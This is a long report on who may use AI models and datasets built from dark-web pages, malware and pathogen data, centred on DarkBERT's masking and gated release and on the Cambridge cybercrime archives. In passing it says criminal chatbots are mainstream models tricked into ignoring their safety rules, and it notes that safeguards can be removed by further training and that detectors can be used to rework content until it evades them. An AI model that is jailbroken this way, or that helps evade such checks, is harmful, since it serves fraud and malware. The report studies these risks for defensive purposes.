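# Access to AI models trained on criminal or hazardous data for defensive research

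## What these models are and what a release decision controls

A model built to recognise criminal or dangerous material usually has to learn from examples of it. Security companies, police forces and public-health researchers therefore train AI models on data that many developers would rather leave out, such as dark-web pages, malicious software, images of child sexual abuse and the genetic sequences of viruses. Such a model helps defenders find threats but may also help the people who pose them, so its maker has to decide who may use it, in what form and under what checks. Much of that decision concerns access to the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without the maker's involvement.

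### Why defenders want such data

Ordinary training data does not teach a model how criminals write. The dark web is a part of the internet that search engines do not index and that users reach through special software such as Tor. In *DarkBERT*, Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023) blanked out the drug's name in a dark-web advertisement for a Dutch MDMA pill. A model tuned on a Reddit forum about drugs suggested words like "singer" and "sculptor" for the blank, because a profession tends to follow "Dutch" on the ordinary web. The paper's own model, also called DarkBERT and trained on dark-web pages, suggested "pills" and "oxy".

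Criminals keep changing their malware, so classifiers get worse at detecting programs newer than their training data. To keep classifiers current, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files for *EMBER2024*. These include 6,315 malicious files that were initially missed by all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal, so researchers can measure how well a classifier detects malware that other tools miss. The team published the files' labels, numerical features and digital fingerprints but withheld the files themselves. Anyone who wants the files needs an access key from VirusTotal.

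Models trained on pathogen data can provide early warning. *METAGENE-1* (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on over 1.5 trillion base pairs of DNA and RNA from American wastewater to detect dangerous or unfamiliar organisms in sewage. The model scored about 93 on a test of distinguishing human pathogens from other sequences, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The best rival scored 88.

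### Models that label and models that write

DarkBERT belongs to a family of models that learn by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Chatbots are built on another family, which writes passages by repeatedly predicting the next word from the preceding ones. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, matches the first design to classification and the second to open-ended writing. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared pairs of models, one of each design, trained on the same data with the same recipe. On a standard classification test, a hidden-word model with 400 million parameters beat a next-word model with a billion, even though the larger model had received extra training in predicting hidden words. The next-word design had the advantage in generating text.

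The model's output is what matters for a release decision. A malware classifier outputs a label, so a criminal who steals it gets no malware, but can use it to test and adjust a malicious program until the classifier no longer flags it. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) acknowledges that an adversary could try this against its own classifier, but notes that the released material contains nothing new for attacking anyone. A generator's output can itself be harmful, as with a fraudulent email, a working attack program or a protein sequence. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse some requests, but they can't do this with a model that reads and writes only biological sequences, because it cannot detect what the user intends. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that safety has to depend mostly on controls outside such models.

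Releasing the labelling models and holding back the writing ones is not a very reliable safeguard once recipients have the weights, because a labelling model can be turned into a writing one. *dLLM* (2026) reports turning an off-the-shelf fill-in model into a chatbot without changing its design, by fine-tuning it (training it further) on examples of instructions and answers. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) pursues the same kind of ability with fewer resources. Neither paper shows that a converted crime-trained model would be any good at crime, but they do show that a recipient with modest skill can make a fill-in model do more than fill in blanks.

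METAGENE-1 also blurs the boundary between detectors and generators, because it was built for detection but has the architecture of a next-word generator. Liu and colleagues judged the danger of someone using it to design pathogens to be minimal, partly because it was trained on fragments of only 100 to 300 base pairs and can handle only short inputs. They released the weights openly and called for thorough safety tests before anyone does the same with a larger successor. Their argument is reasonable for one small model, but it rests on that model's limits, since the makers' intentions don't restrict what others can do with the weights.

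### Two kinds of harm

A release can harm people in two separate ways. Confidentiality harm affects people whose information is in the training data, such as a patient, a fraud victim or a child in a photograph. Capability harm results from people using what a model can do or teach, regardless of whom the training data describe.

Confidentiality harm can come from the model as well as the data, because a model memorises pieces of its training data and someone may later recover them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) explains that models memorise portions of their training data but far from all of it. The standard test gives a model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of a 100-token passage from the training data and counts a success if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Successes are more common with larger models and with passages that recur more often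 in the data, according to research reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). The problem mainly concerns generators. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) cites GPT-2, an early OpenAI model from which researchers extracted people's names and addresses. The paper also warns that a test for exact copies misses near-copies.

Fill-in models seem safer in this respect, but how much safer is uncertain. Jin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which simple methods failed to extract sensitive details from a model of DarkBERT's type trained on clinical notes. They thought cleverer attacks might still work, so they masked or removed identifying details before training the version they meant to release. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) sets out to measure a further difficulty with medical models, which is that general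 medical knowledge and leaked patient records can look alike from outside. Predicting insulin after a diabetes diagnosis shows that a model has learned some medicine, but supplying a particular patient's rare diagnosis may mean it has leaked a record.

A model's capabilities can cause harm even if it leaks none of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms from its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on human-infecting viruses made Evo 2 better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and which coronavirus variants escape immunity. The worry in this case is what the model can do, since no patient's privacy was at stake.

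Custodians of restricted health data guard mainly against confidentiality harm, while those who hold hazardous data often face capability harm, or both. Dark-web pages contain stolen personal details as well as criminal know-how. Abuse images depict real children and could also be used to train a generator to make more. A remedy for one harm may not reduce the other. For example, masking every email address in a forum archive protects the people who own the addresses but doesn't remove the techniques that forum members shared.

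### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the usual choice between open and closed with six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lays out a similar scale. Both scales deal mainly with models. Where the training data are also sensitive, custodians can provide access through an enclave or let researchers send code to the data. The table lists forms of access from least to most controlled.

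| Form | What the user holds | What the maker can revoke | What the maker cannot get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A full copy, no questions asked | The official download page | Every copy already taken |
| Gated weights | A full copy, after approval | Permission to use it; later downloads | The copy, and any copies of it |
| Hosted access | An account | The account, or the whole service | Answers already given |
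| Enclave | A login to a controlled computing environment | The login and the project | Files already exported |
| Code sent to the data | Results only | Permission for the next run | Results already returned |

Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down a model released with open weights, which stops many casual users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated users find a copy elsewhere and can remove safeguards by further training. The maker also cannot force anyone to install a fix. Open weights still help defenders, because more outsiders can look for flaws and an organisation with sensitive files can run the model on its own machines instead of sending those files to anyone else.

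Gated release adds an approval step before users can download the model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind does this with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights, while anyone can use a hosted version. After the download, the developer relies on the licence to control what users do with the model. For riskier tools, the paper recommends licences that forbid passing the model on, perhaps with a signature instead of a click to accept. The approval step reliably gives the developer a record of who downloaded the model. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, similarly argued that legitimate researchers should have access to hazardous data, but that nobody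 should post it where people can download it without a record.

With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and users send it requests. The provider can log and screen those requests, suspend an account, and repair the model for everyone at once. Carter and Butchello would therefore require anyone who wants a full copy of a high-risk tool to show a specific project that needs it, but would let people query the hosted version if they are identifiable and have a reason. Although hosting is the tighter form of release, it can give more people access than open weights do, because downloaded weights are of little use without computers and expertise. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access for this reason.

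An enclave, also called a secure or trusted research environment, suits people who need to work on the data themselves. They log in, analyse the data inside, and take out only what the custodian approves. In a stricter arrangement, the researcher writes a program and the custodian runs it on the data, so the researcher never needs to see a record. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English health records, works in a similar way. Bloomfield and colleagues propose extending such environments to dangerous pathogen data and barring the export of weights from models trained there on the most hazardous material. They acknowledge that the health examples have not had to support large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

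### What the safeguards can do

Vetting means checking who applicants are, where they work and what they intend to do. It happens before access is granted and can keep out strangers and people with no plausible purpose. Carter and Butchello propose checks that get stricter as the risk rises: email address and affiliation for low-risk tools, then a video call or identity document and evidence of scientific work, then funding papers or a colleague who can vouch for the project. This is tiered access, in which different users get different amounts of data or capability according to need and trust. Such checks can disadvantage newcomers, especially in the Global South, because the usual signs of legitimacy favour well-funded, established institutions. Vetting also doesn't stop someone else from using an approved person's account. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) describes outsiders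 using approved colleagues' accounts to export health data from an enclave that had no output check.

A data use agreement is a contract that binds an approved user or institution to stated purposes and security duties. It cannot physically stop a breach, but it allows breaches to be punished, for instance with a ban on the researcher and the whole institution, and that prospect may make users more careful. It does not bind a third party who obtains a stray copy, and it cannot be enforced against a breach that nobody has noticed.

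The output check, or airlock, is an inspection of files before they leave an enclave, so it can stop a leak before it happens. Inspectors look for different things depending on the harm. In health research, they look for results that identify someone. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a search for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions. Both inspections are hard to apply to a trained model, because its weights are a long list of numbers and reading them does not reveal what the model has memorised or can do.

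Audit logs record who did what with data or a model, and when. If someone reads them, they can help to detect misuse and assign blame. Software can flag odd patterns, such as a surge of downloads in the week before a researcher leaves a job, or a login from an unexpected country. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that custodians lack good records of normal behaviour to compare against, so false alarms are likely. The form of release also limits what can be logged. A host can log every request, but the maker of a downloadable model can log only the download.

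### The Five Safes

British data services already had a way of thinking about these checks together. The Five Safes framework began at the Office for National Statistics, and health research environments across the UK took it up in 2020, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. It consists of five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data?
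- Safe people: can these users handle the data properly?
- Safe data: how much could the data themselves give away?
- Safe settings: does the place of work prevent misuse and mistakes?
- Safe outputs: could the results expose anyone?

According to the Five Safes website, the answers must be judged together, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, up to a point. A thoroughly anonymised table can go to anybody, while a detailed medical record may be acceptable in a locked-down enclave with trained users and checked outputs.

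Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the framework applies cleanly to hazardous biological data, with tiers of danger instead of tiers of identifiability. That seems right for people, projects and settings, but "safe data" is harder to transfer. A statistician can often remove names and keep the pattern she wanted to study, but in a dataset about what makes a virus spread, the dangerous part may be what the researcher needs. The other four parts of the framework must then provide more of the protection.

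Each of the eight cases that follow centers on a decision about access, and together they cover most of these forms of release. DarkBERT, the shared archives of cybercrime forums and malware, and the tools for detecting child abuse imagery all involve criminal material. Claude Mythos Preview is a powerful general-purpose model that was not specially trained on such material, but Anthropic also had to choose which defenders to trust with it. The biological case concerns data that are hazardous but not criminal. The last three cases concern restricted information about ordinary people: the US National Institutes of Health's genomic data, UK Biobank, and Foresight, a model trained on patient records. The report includes them because custodians of such data have used the same checks for longer, and there is a longer record of breaches and weak enforcement.

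## DarkBERT: dark-web model weights given to approved academics

The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) built DarkBERT with S2W, a South Korean company that sells intelligence about online threats. The model is small and mainly sorts web pages, but its makers protected it by cleaning the training text, keeping that text private, and giving the weights only to academics who applied. Within three months of the paper's appearance, a seller of criminal chatbots claimed to have a copy.

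### From six million pages to a training set

Jin and colleagues started with addresses from public lists and Ahmia, a search engine for Tor sites, and ran a crawler that followed links from those pages to new ones. The crawler saved only text, so the team never collected the images of child sexual abuse that are easy to find on the dark web. They kept only the English pages, about 6.1 million.

S2W's *Beyond General LLMs* (2025) gives the training set as roughly six million pages, but the model was trained on only 1.73 million, or 5.83 gigabytes of text. Jin and colleagues removed pages under 500 characters, which were mostly error messages and login screens, and pages over 10,000 characters, which were mostly keyword lists and repeated strings. A classifier labeled 41.7% of the remaining 5.4 million pages as pornography. To keep one subject from dominating, they deleted pages at random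 from the largest categories, and they also removed duplicates.

The hacking category shrank more than any other, from 801,330 pages to 57,183, partly because three quarters of its text was duplicated. It made up about 3% of the final pages. The model was therefore trained on far more material about electronics, drugs and cryptocurrency than about hacking, though people sometimes describe it as a store of hackers' knowledge.

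The team then masked the text, replacing email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network) and Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin addresses with placeholder labels. They also replaced any unbroken string of 38 or more characters. Most of those strings were file fingerprints, scraps of code and other text with no meaning as language, and the team did not want the model to learn executable content. Masking was therefore mainly a privacy measure, but it also removed a little dangerous material. It would not have removed a program written in ordinary short words or a plain-English explanation of a fraud.

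The team started from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words that had already learned general English, and continued its training on the dark-web pages. They trained two versions with identical settings, one on the raw text and one on the masked text. Each took about 15 days on four Nvidia A100 chips. A criminal group with a modest budget could afford that, and anyone who installs Tor can crawl the same sites. Restricting DarkBERT makes such a group do its own crawling and training, but it can't stop the group from building a similar model.

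### Whether masking made the model worse

Jin and colleagues compared both versions with RoBERTa and with BERT, an older fill-in model from Google, on three kinds of task.

The first task was sorting dark-web pages by subject. The team used two labelled collections, DUTA (6,524 pages in 13 categories, after removing the smallest categories) and CoDA (8,855 pages in 10 categories). The second task was spotting leak sites, where ransomware gangs name their victims and threaten to publish stolen files. The team gathered 105 pages from the sites of 54 gangs and mixed them with 679 pages on similar subjects so that the task would not be too easy. The third task was picking out forum threads that a security analyst would want to see, such as an offer of a company's customer records or of malware aimed at popular software. Two professional analysts labelled 1,873 threads from RaidForums, a large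 hacking forum, and its successors, and judged 249 noteworthy.

The scores below are F1 scores, with a maximum of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, with recall, the share of items deserving a flag that the model flagged. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing. In the last two columns, raw DarkBERT read unmasked text and the other models read masked text.

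| Model | DUTA pages | CoDA pages | Leak sites | Noteworthy threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (keeps capitals) | 77.09 | 92.13 | 70.13 | 28.81 |
| BERT (ignores capitals) | 78.19 | 92.75 | 70.77 | 26.16 |
| RoBERTa | 78.63 | 93.31 | 44.31 | 18.71 |
| DarkBERT, raw | 80.01 | 94.25 | 79.98 | 52.85 |
| DarkBERT, masked | 79.98 | 94.29 | 84.11 | 54.17 |

Masking did not noticeably reduce performance in these tests. The two versions of DarkBERT are almost level at sorting pages, and the masked one is ahead on the other tasks. But no test measured the effect of masking by itself. When sorting pages, both versions read masked text, so the raw version could not use anything it had learned from real addresses. In the other two tests, the team changed the training text and the test text together. The samples were also small, and the masked version's advantage in recall on leak sites comes to about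 one page in 105. The results rule out serious damage on these tasks, which is enough to justify releasing the masked version, but they don't show that masking improves a model.

Jin and colleagues suspected that the effect of masking depends on the task. A leak site can be full of long cryptocurrency addresses, which the model breaks into meaningless fragments, so masking them helps. But a forum post is short, and a web address in it may be the only sign that the victim is a major company. Masking that address can make an important thread look the same as a trivial one.

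A year later, the same group's *Ignore Me But Don't Replace Me* (Jang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of handling web addresses, file fingerprints and similar strings in cybersecurity writing, which earlier projects in other fields had often discarded as noise. The model trained with their preferred method, CyBERTuned, beat other cybersecurity models on most tasks. S2W says CyBERTuned uses informative strings, including IP and email addresses, and calls such indicators critical for detecting threats. The company had masked every email address in DarkBERT. The two approaches can be consistent, because an address in a malware report is usually there because an analyst judged it useful, while an address on a dark-web page may belong to someone whose details a thief is selling. Still, masking probably does weaken some kinds of detection, and DarkBERT's tests were not designed to measure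 that effect.

How much defenders gain from dark-web training also depends on the task. For sorting CoDA pages, masked DarkBERT beats ordinary RoBERTa by only one point, so a police unit with that job could use the ordinary model and lose very little. For detecting noteworthy threads, DarkBERT scores nearly twice as high as the better BERT model. But it caught only 45% of the 249 noteworthy threads, so it could help an analyst decide what to read first but could not replace the reading. RoBERTa is a poor baseline for these harder tasks because it did much worse than BERT, an older model. Jin and colleagues note the drop without explaining it.

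In a smaller experiment, a version of DarkBERT tuned on drug pages was given the name of a drug and had to suggest slang terms for it. Six of its first ten suggestions were right, against four for a model tuned on Reddit. Over the first fifty suggestions, the Reddit model did better, with 52% right against 42%. Jin and colleagues blame the answer key, which came from a US Drug Enforcement Administration report and lacked dark-web names for pills, such as "Tesla" and "champagne". Their explanation is plausible, but DarkBERT's advantage on longer lists remains unproven.

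### Whether private details can still come out

The list of masks has no entry for people's names, forum usernames, street addresses or payment card numbers, and a card number is too short to be masked as a 38-character string. Jin and colleagues mention masking phone numbers, but their table of placeholders doesn't include one for them. The training set contained about 253,000 pages that the classifier labelled financial, a category that includes sellers of credit card data, so some victims' details could easily have gone unmasked.

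The team, however, reported "extensive testing" and concluded that inferring sensitive data from the masked version was "infeasible". They tested the model by asking it to fill in blanks and to suggest related words. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, the details they tried to recover or the success rate. It also doesn't report the same tests on the raw version, which would have been the most useful comparison, because if that version had also failed to produce anyone's email address, masking was not what protected the addresses.

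"Infeasible" is too strong, because that evidence shows only that some simple attempts failed. Elsewhere in the paper, the team accepts that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. A better test would take a name known to be in the training text, blank it out of its original sentence, and check whether DarkBERT ranks the name higher than a model that never saw the page does. Researchers have more developed tests for memorised training data, which come up again with the medical model Foresight.

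Even so, the risk is probably low. A fill-in model needs the surrounding text to supply a missing word, so an attacker would already have to know most of a record. Names and card numbers also usually span several tokens, and the attacker would have to recover all of them. An attacker would more likely use DarkBERT to check a guess about someone, but it would be unreliable for that.

Withholding the training text was the more dependable protection, because anyone who had the text could read the names in it. Jin and colleagues were following the custom of their field, where the DUTA and CoDA collections were available only on request and only for academic research. S2W now lists CoDA, which has about 10,000 pages, on its account at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

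### Who can get a copy

The paper by Jin and colleagues appeared in May 2023 without a model to download. Readers on Hugging Face soon asked for one. One of its authors replied that the team was preparing a consent form to restrict the model to academic research, and expected the form to be ready by early July. The form asked for a name, an institution and a matching institutional email address, according to Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon* (2023). An applicant who had used the wrong address asked to try again, and the author agreed.

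S2W also distributes the weights through a gated page on Hugging Face. Jin and colleagues require applicants to provide an institutional email address and state their research purpose, according to a summary by the software company PromptLayer. Someone reviews each request by hand. Approved users must follow the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, use the model only for non-profit academic research, and not share it.

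The last condition is hard to reconcile with the licence listed on the model's page, CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets anyone share copies for noncommercial purposes as long as they credit the maker. A researcher who gave the weights to a colleague could cite the licence, while S2W could cite its access terms. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a gated release, because after the download the contract is the only control the maker has left.

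S2W owns DarkBERT's Hugging Face page, so it decides who gets access. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that page owners can approve or reject each request, withdraw approval later, and download a record of requests. For gated datasets, Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* says this record includes each applicant's username, full name and email address, the outcome, and the dates of the request and the review. S2W can therefore find out who applied and when, but not what anyone does with the model after downloading it.

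S2W's account lists 578 downloads of DarkBERT, which was last updated in July 2024. One user may download the files many times, so the count may exceed the number of users, but it suggests that copies are now on many machines.

One exchange on DarkBERT's discussion board gives a little evidence of how strict the reviewers are. An approved user wrote about struggling with errors and not knowing whether the model could give detailed responses. Another user, who had tried and failed to get access, replied that the first was very lucky. A third explained how to send the model a sentence with a blank in it and get back a word. S2W had therefore kept some people out, or at least waiting. It had also approved someone who did not know that DarkBERT only fills in blanks, although a research proposal would normally have to explain what the model was for. One exchange can't show how S2W handles requests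 in general, but S2W may not examine applicants' purposes very closely.

The academic rule shuts out many of the defenders the model is meant for. S2W announced DarkBERT as a help to cybersecurity professionals and international law enforcement, but a police analyst or a bank's security team has no university address. They can instead buy S2W's products, two of which, Xarvis and Quaxar, use DarkBERT, according to the company. Academics get the riskier form of access, a full copy of the model, while paying customers get its results inside a product that S2W runs or supplies. The noncommercial condition protects the company's business as well as the public, and it is hard to tell from outside which purpose shaped it more.

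### What an institutional address proves

An email check of this kind shows that the applicant can read messages sent to a university mailbox, but not that the mailbox is theirs. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker who was working with the security company SlashNext, said in August 2023 that university email addresses were easy to get, and Security Boulevard reported his estimate that one would cost about $3 on a dark-web forum. A stolen account passes the check because the institution did issue the address.

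Carter and Butchello would require more than an email address and affiliation for any tool that isn't low-risk, so by their standard S2W treated DarkBERT as low-risk. That seems about right for a model that fills in masked words, but the check is so easy to defeat that S2W should not count on it to stop a determined criminal. A reviewer could do better with little extra work, for example by writing to the applicant's department through the contact details on its website. That would give the owner of a stolen mailbox a chance to say they had not requested the model.

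### The seller who claimed to have DarkBERT

Kelley brought up email addresses because he thought that someone might already have used one to request the model. He had posed as a buyer and approached a seller called CanadianKingpin12, who was advertising FraudGPT, a chatbot for fraudsters. The seller mentioned two other products, DarkBART and DarkBERT, and sent a video of DarkBERT. SlashNext published Kelley's account on 1 August 2023. The Korean team had hoped to have its request form ready a few weeks earlier, so a fraudulent request was just possible in that time.

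Security Boulevard reports that the seller, CanadianKingpin12, first spoke of developing a bot named DarkBERT and later in the conversation claimed to have access to it already. Kelley suspected that the seller was passing off S2W's model as their own work. *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART* (Basan, 2023) reports that Kelley also speculated that the seller had obtained the model by pretending to do research. Dark Reading's *'DarkBERT' GPT-Based Malware Trains Up on the Entire Dark Web*, however, says that S2W's model was to power DarkBART and that the product named DarkBERT was wholly separate from S2W's model. Datanami (2023) said it was unclear whether the seller had access at all.

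None of these reports includes evidence that would settle the question, such as a file that matches S2W's weights or an output that only the Korean model would give. They contain only the seller's claim and video, passed on by the researcher who was posing as a customer. CanadianKingpin12 had an obvious motive to use the DarkBERT name, which had become famous on social media in the spring. S2W had encouraged the comparison with chatbots by releasing demonstration videos that showed DarkBERT beside ChatGPT and Google's Bard.

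*Malla* (2024), a study of AI services sold to criminals, records a "DarkBERT" advertised in August 2023 at $90 a month for writing malicious code and phishing emails. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, found one at $110 a month on a Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel, alongside FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkGPT. By the end of August the channel had removed all four. They found promotional material but no proof that any of the products worked, and doubted that one small operation could have paid to develop four language models in so short a time. They guessed that customers would be paying for ChatGPT or Bard, reached through stolen accounts, with instructions added to get round the safety rules.

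Sancho and Ciancaglini wrongly supposed that S2W did not offer DarkBERT to outsiders. S2W did offer it to academics, so this was a poor reason to conclude that the advertised product probably shared only its name with the Korean model. Their main argument still holds, because it rests on the cost of building such models and the lack of any working example. Cybersixgill, an Israeli security firm, similarly told Datanami that there were plenty of advertisements for such tools but hardly any user reviews. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* reported that criminals on the forums its researchers read had doubts too.

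### Could a fill-in model do what the seller advertised?

The advertised DarkBERT was supposed to help customers run scams, write ransomware, find unpatched flaws in critical systems, and handle images through Google Lens. The Korean model can do very little of this. It ranks words to fill a blank in a sentence, and it accepts at most 512 tokens at a time and no images. It doesn't hold conversations, as Joelprakash04 and others discovered. Its training set had relatively few hacking pages, and the masking had removed long strings of code from the version S2W released.

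Someone could try to turn it into a chatbot. As the first section described, researchers have since given fill-in models that ability through further training. But a seller in July 2023 would have had to do this within weeks, with a small model whose special knowledge was mostly of dark-web vocabulary. An openly available next-word model would have been a much easier starting point. The maker of WormGPT, another criminal chatbot from that summer, said in an interview that he had started from one, GPT-J, which has six billion parameters. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was probably the only real custom model among those they saw on Hack Forums, where its author sold it. GPT-J was better than DarkBERT for generating scam emails, and people could get it without faking an affiliation.

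Evading detection, as with the malware classifiers described earlier, is a more realistic misuse of the model than writing ransomware. A criminal with the weights could train a similar detector and reword a post until the detector misses it. S2W's own products might still catch the post, because the criminal would not have their final classifiers. No seller seems to have advertised the model for evasion.

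By 2026 the market had moved as Sancho and Ciancaglini expected. Rapid7, a security company, describes FraudGPT as a basic wrapper around mainstream companies' models, which FraudGPT's operators have tricked into ignoring their rules. The confusion over the DarkBERT name has also lasted. Claremont Graduate University (2025) still listed DarkBERT among products of "AI-powered criminal enterprise", without mentioning the Korean model. The affair has damaged S2W's reputation, but it has produced no good evidence that anyone bypassed the restrictions on access to the model.

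### Two releases that went worse

DarkBERT's weights could still leak despite the restrictions on access. When the model was new, Hahn predicted in *DarkBERT is trained with data from the Dark Web* that it might soon circulate unofficially, because that had just happened to LLaMA, Meta's family of models that predict the next word. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied, on condition that they did not use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to a full copy on the forum 4chan.

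Meta asked websites to take copies down but went on approving researchers, although approval could do little to limit access once a single copy had leaked. In June, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to ask Meta how it had weighed the risks before such a loosely controlled release. In July, Meta dropped its research-only restriction and let the public, including most businesses, download the next version, Llama 2.

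Such leaks become more likely as more people receive a copy. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of passing the model on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Vetting can lower *p*, but a popular model has so many applicants that even careful vetting may not be enough. DarkBERT's best protection may have been that few people had a use for it. LLaMA could write essays and code, so many people wanted a copy and had a reason to share it.

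In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, released GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that he had trained on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, a forum known for racist abuse. Before the release, he had let bots running the model post there thousands of times without telling readers. He called this a prank. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning it. Hugging Face first switched off the hosted version and then blocked downloads, but people who already had the weights kept them.

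Vetting recipients would not have prevented the episode, because the model's own maker misused it. Masking would not have helped much either, because the danger came from what the model could write.

This is also the main reason to be careful about copying S2W's arrangement for a different kind of model. Jin and colleagues wrote that they planned to move to newer designs and add other languages. A large next-word model trained on the same dark-web pages could write some of what CanadianKingpin12 advertised, and requiring a university email address would be very weak protection for it. Hosted access would suit such a model better, because S2W could cut off anyone using it for fraud.

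## Cybercrime forum archives and malware collections shared with researchers

S2W gave academics a trained model but did not share the dark-web text. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, a research group at the University of Cambridge, gives academics its archived forum text, and they can train their own models on it if they follow a contract. People who collect malware also have to choose whether to share their data, and some have put millions of malicious programs on the open internet.

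### How the Cambridge archive works

Before the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre opened in October 2015, researchers who studied cybercrime forums usually wrote their own software to copy the pages, and each ended up with a small, ageing snapshot that nobody else could check. The Centre copies forums continuously and shares the data with researchers. Its main collection, CrimeBB, had about 48 million posts from four forums in 2018. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) reports more than 129 million posts from 40 forums in six languages. Another collection, ExtremeBB, covers white-supremacist, misogynist and harassment forums.

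The Centre limits access to academics, in a gated release of data rather than model weights. According to Pete and Chua, in *An Assessment of the Usability of Cybercrime Datasets*, applicants briefly describe their project so that the Centre can judge whether the data are relevant. They then sign a legal agreement, which the Centre sometimes has to settle with their institution as well. The ethics committee at the applicant's institution must approve every project, according to *ExtremeBB* (Vu, Wilson and colleagues, 2021). Approved researchers download a copy of the database and receive later updates without applying again.

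According to Wilson, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Collecting Public Domain Data for Tracking Cybercrime and Online Extremism*, the licence allows only research, and researchers must make their results public and tell the Centre who is using the data and what they have published. The terms are stricter for XIN, a collection of 1.3 million posts from a Russian-English hacking forum that admits members only by invitation or for a fee. Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2026), in *Crime VIP*, forbid recipients to identify the forum's members or name the forum, because criminals there might retaliate against the researchers or the company that lent them an account.

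The Centre does little to make the text itself safer. Mischinger and colleagues counted 214,889 email addresses, 108,107 IP addresses and 2,931 Bitcoin addresses in XIN, and released the posts unmodified. S2W masked all three kinds of address before training the version of DarkBERT it released. Unmasked text is more useful for tracing payments or linking accounts, but a leaked copy would expose everything in it.

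In a position paper in *WOMBIR Jan 2021*, Clayton (2021) wrote that the Centre shares data as soon as it collects them and that sometimes "we have not even looked at it ourselves". The Centre has good reason to share data early, since criminals change their methods quickly and two-year-old data are much less useful. But it therefore cannot always tell recipients what the data contain. In terms of the Five Safes, it relies on safe people and safe projects and does much less to ensure safe data.

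The main exception is images. The Centre's software saves only text, to avoid collecting illegal pictures, and about 6% of ExtremeBB's posts are empty as a result. The database keeps the web addresses of the images, so a recipient could still fetch them.

### A contract term about trained models

Vu and colleagues treat a leak as a breach of contract whether a researcher exposes the data directly or carelessly publishes a model from which someone could extract them. Few data licences of that period covered this second risk. The term is sensible because a language model that has memorised forum posts can output the same email addresses that a stolen copy of the database would contain.

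It is hard to apply because Vu and colleagues do not say what counts as careless or which test a model has to pass. A classifier that only labels posts as offers or questions would be fairly safe to publish. A chatbot trained on the same posts would need testing, and the standard test for exact copies misses near-copies, as the first section described. A cautious researcher might publish no model at all, while a less cautious one might try a few prompts and decide the model is safe to publish.

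The term also covers only harm to confidentiality. Training a model on CrimeBB to write convincing phishing emails would not breach the term if the model never repeated a post. The restriction to research would bar the licensee from using such a model for fraud, but it would not bind someone else who downloaded the published weights.

### Who has used the data, and what went wrong

By 2025 the Centre had agreements covering 473 scholars at 109 institutions in 31 countries. Wilson and colleagues reported 170 researchers in 50 groups for CrimeBB in 2022, not counting Cambridge's own. Pankow and colleagues found 131 publications that used the Centre's data, including 51 by people not currently affiliated with it. Several users told them their research would have been impossible without the data.

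Users complain most often about delays and technical problems. Of the users who answered a survey for the ten-year review, 83.3% were satisfied with the application form, but 23.1% were dissatisfied with the response time. One doctoral student sent a reminder, thinking the Centre had forgotten the application. Pankow and colleagues attribute some of the delay to legal negotiations with the applicant's institution. They did not report how many days applicants waited, so a new applicant can't tell whether to expect a week or several months. Some early users had praised the speed of access in Pete and Chua's survey, but only 16 of 65 people responded to it.

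About a third of respondents also had trouble setting up the database. A psychology professor said the files confused his team, and a master's student whose university would not allow the database software converted everything to spreadsheets. Such workarounds also affect security because they create extra copies in formats that are easy to pass on.

The Centre built a search website, PostCog, mainly to spare people this trouble, and half of the respondents had used it. It could also serve as a safeguard, since a researcher who needs only a few hundred posts could search for them there without holding all 129 million. Carter and Butchello recommend much the same approach for risky biological tools, with full copies going only to projects that need them. At present, though, PostCog licensees can still download everything.

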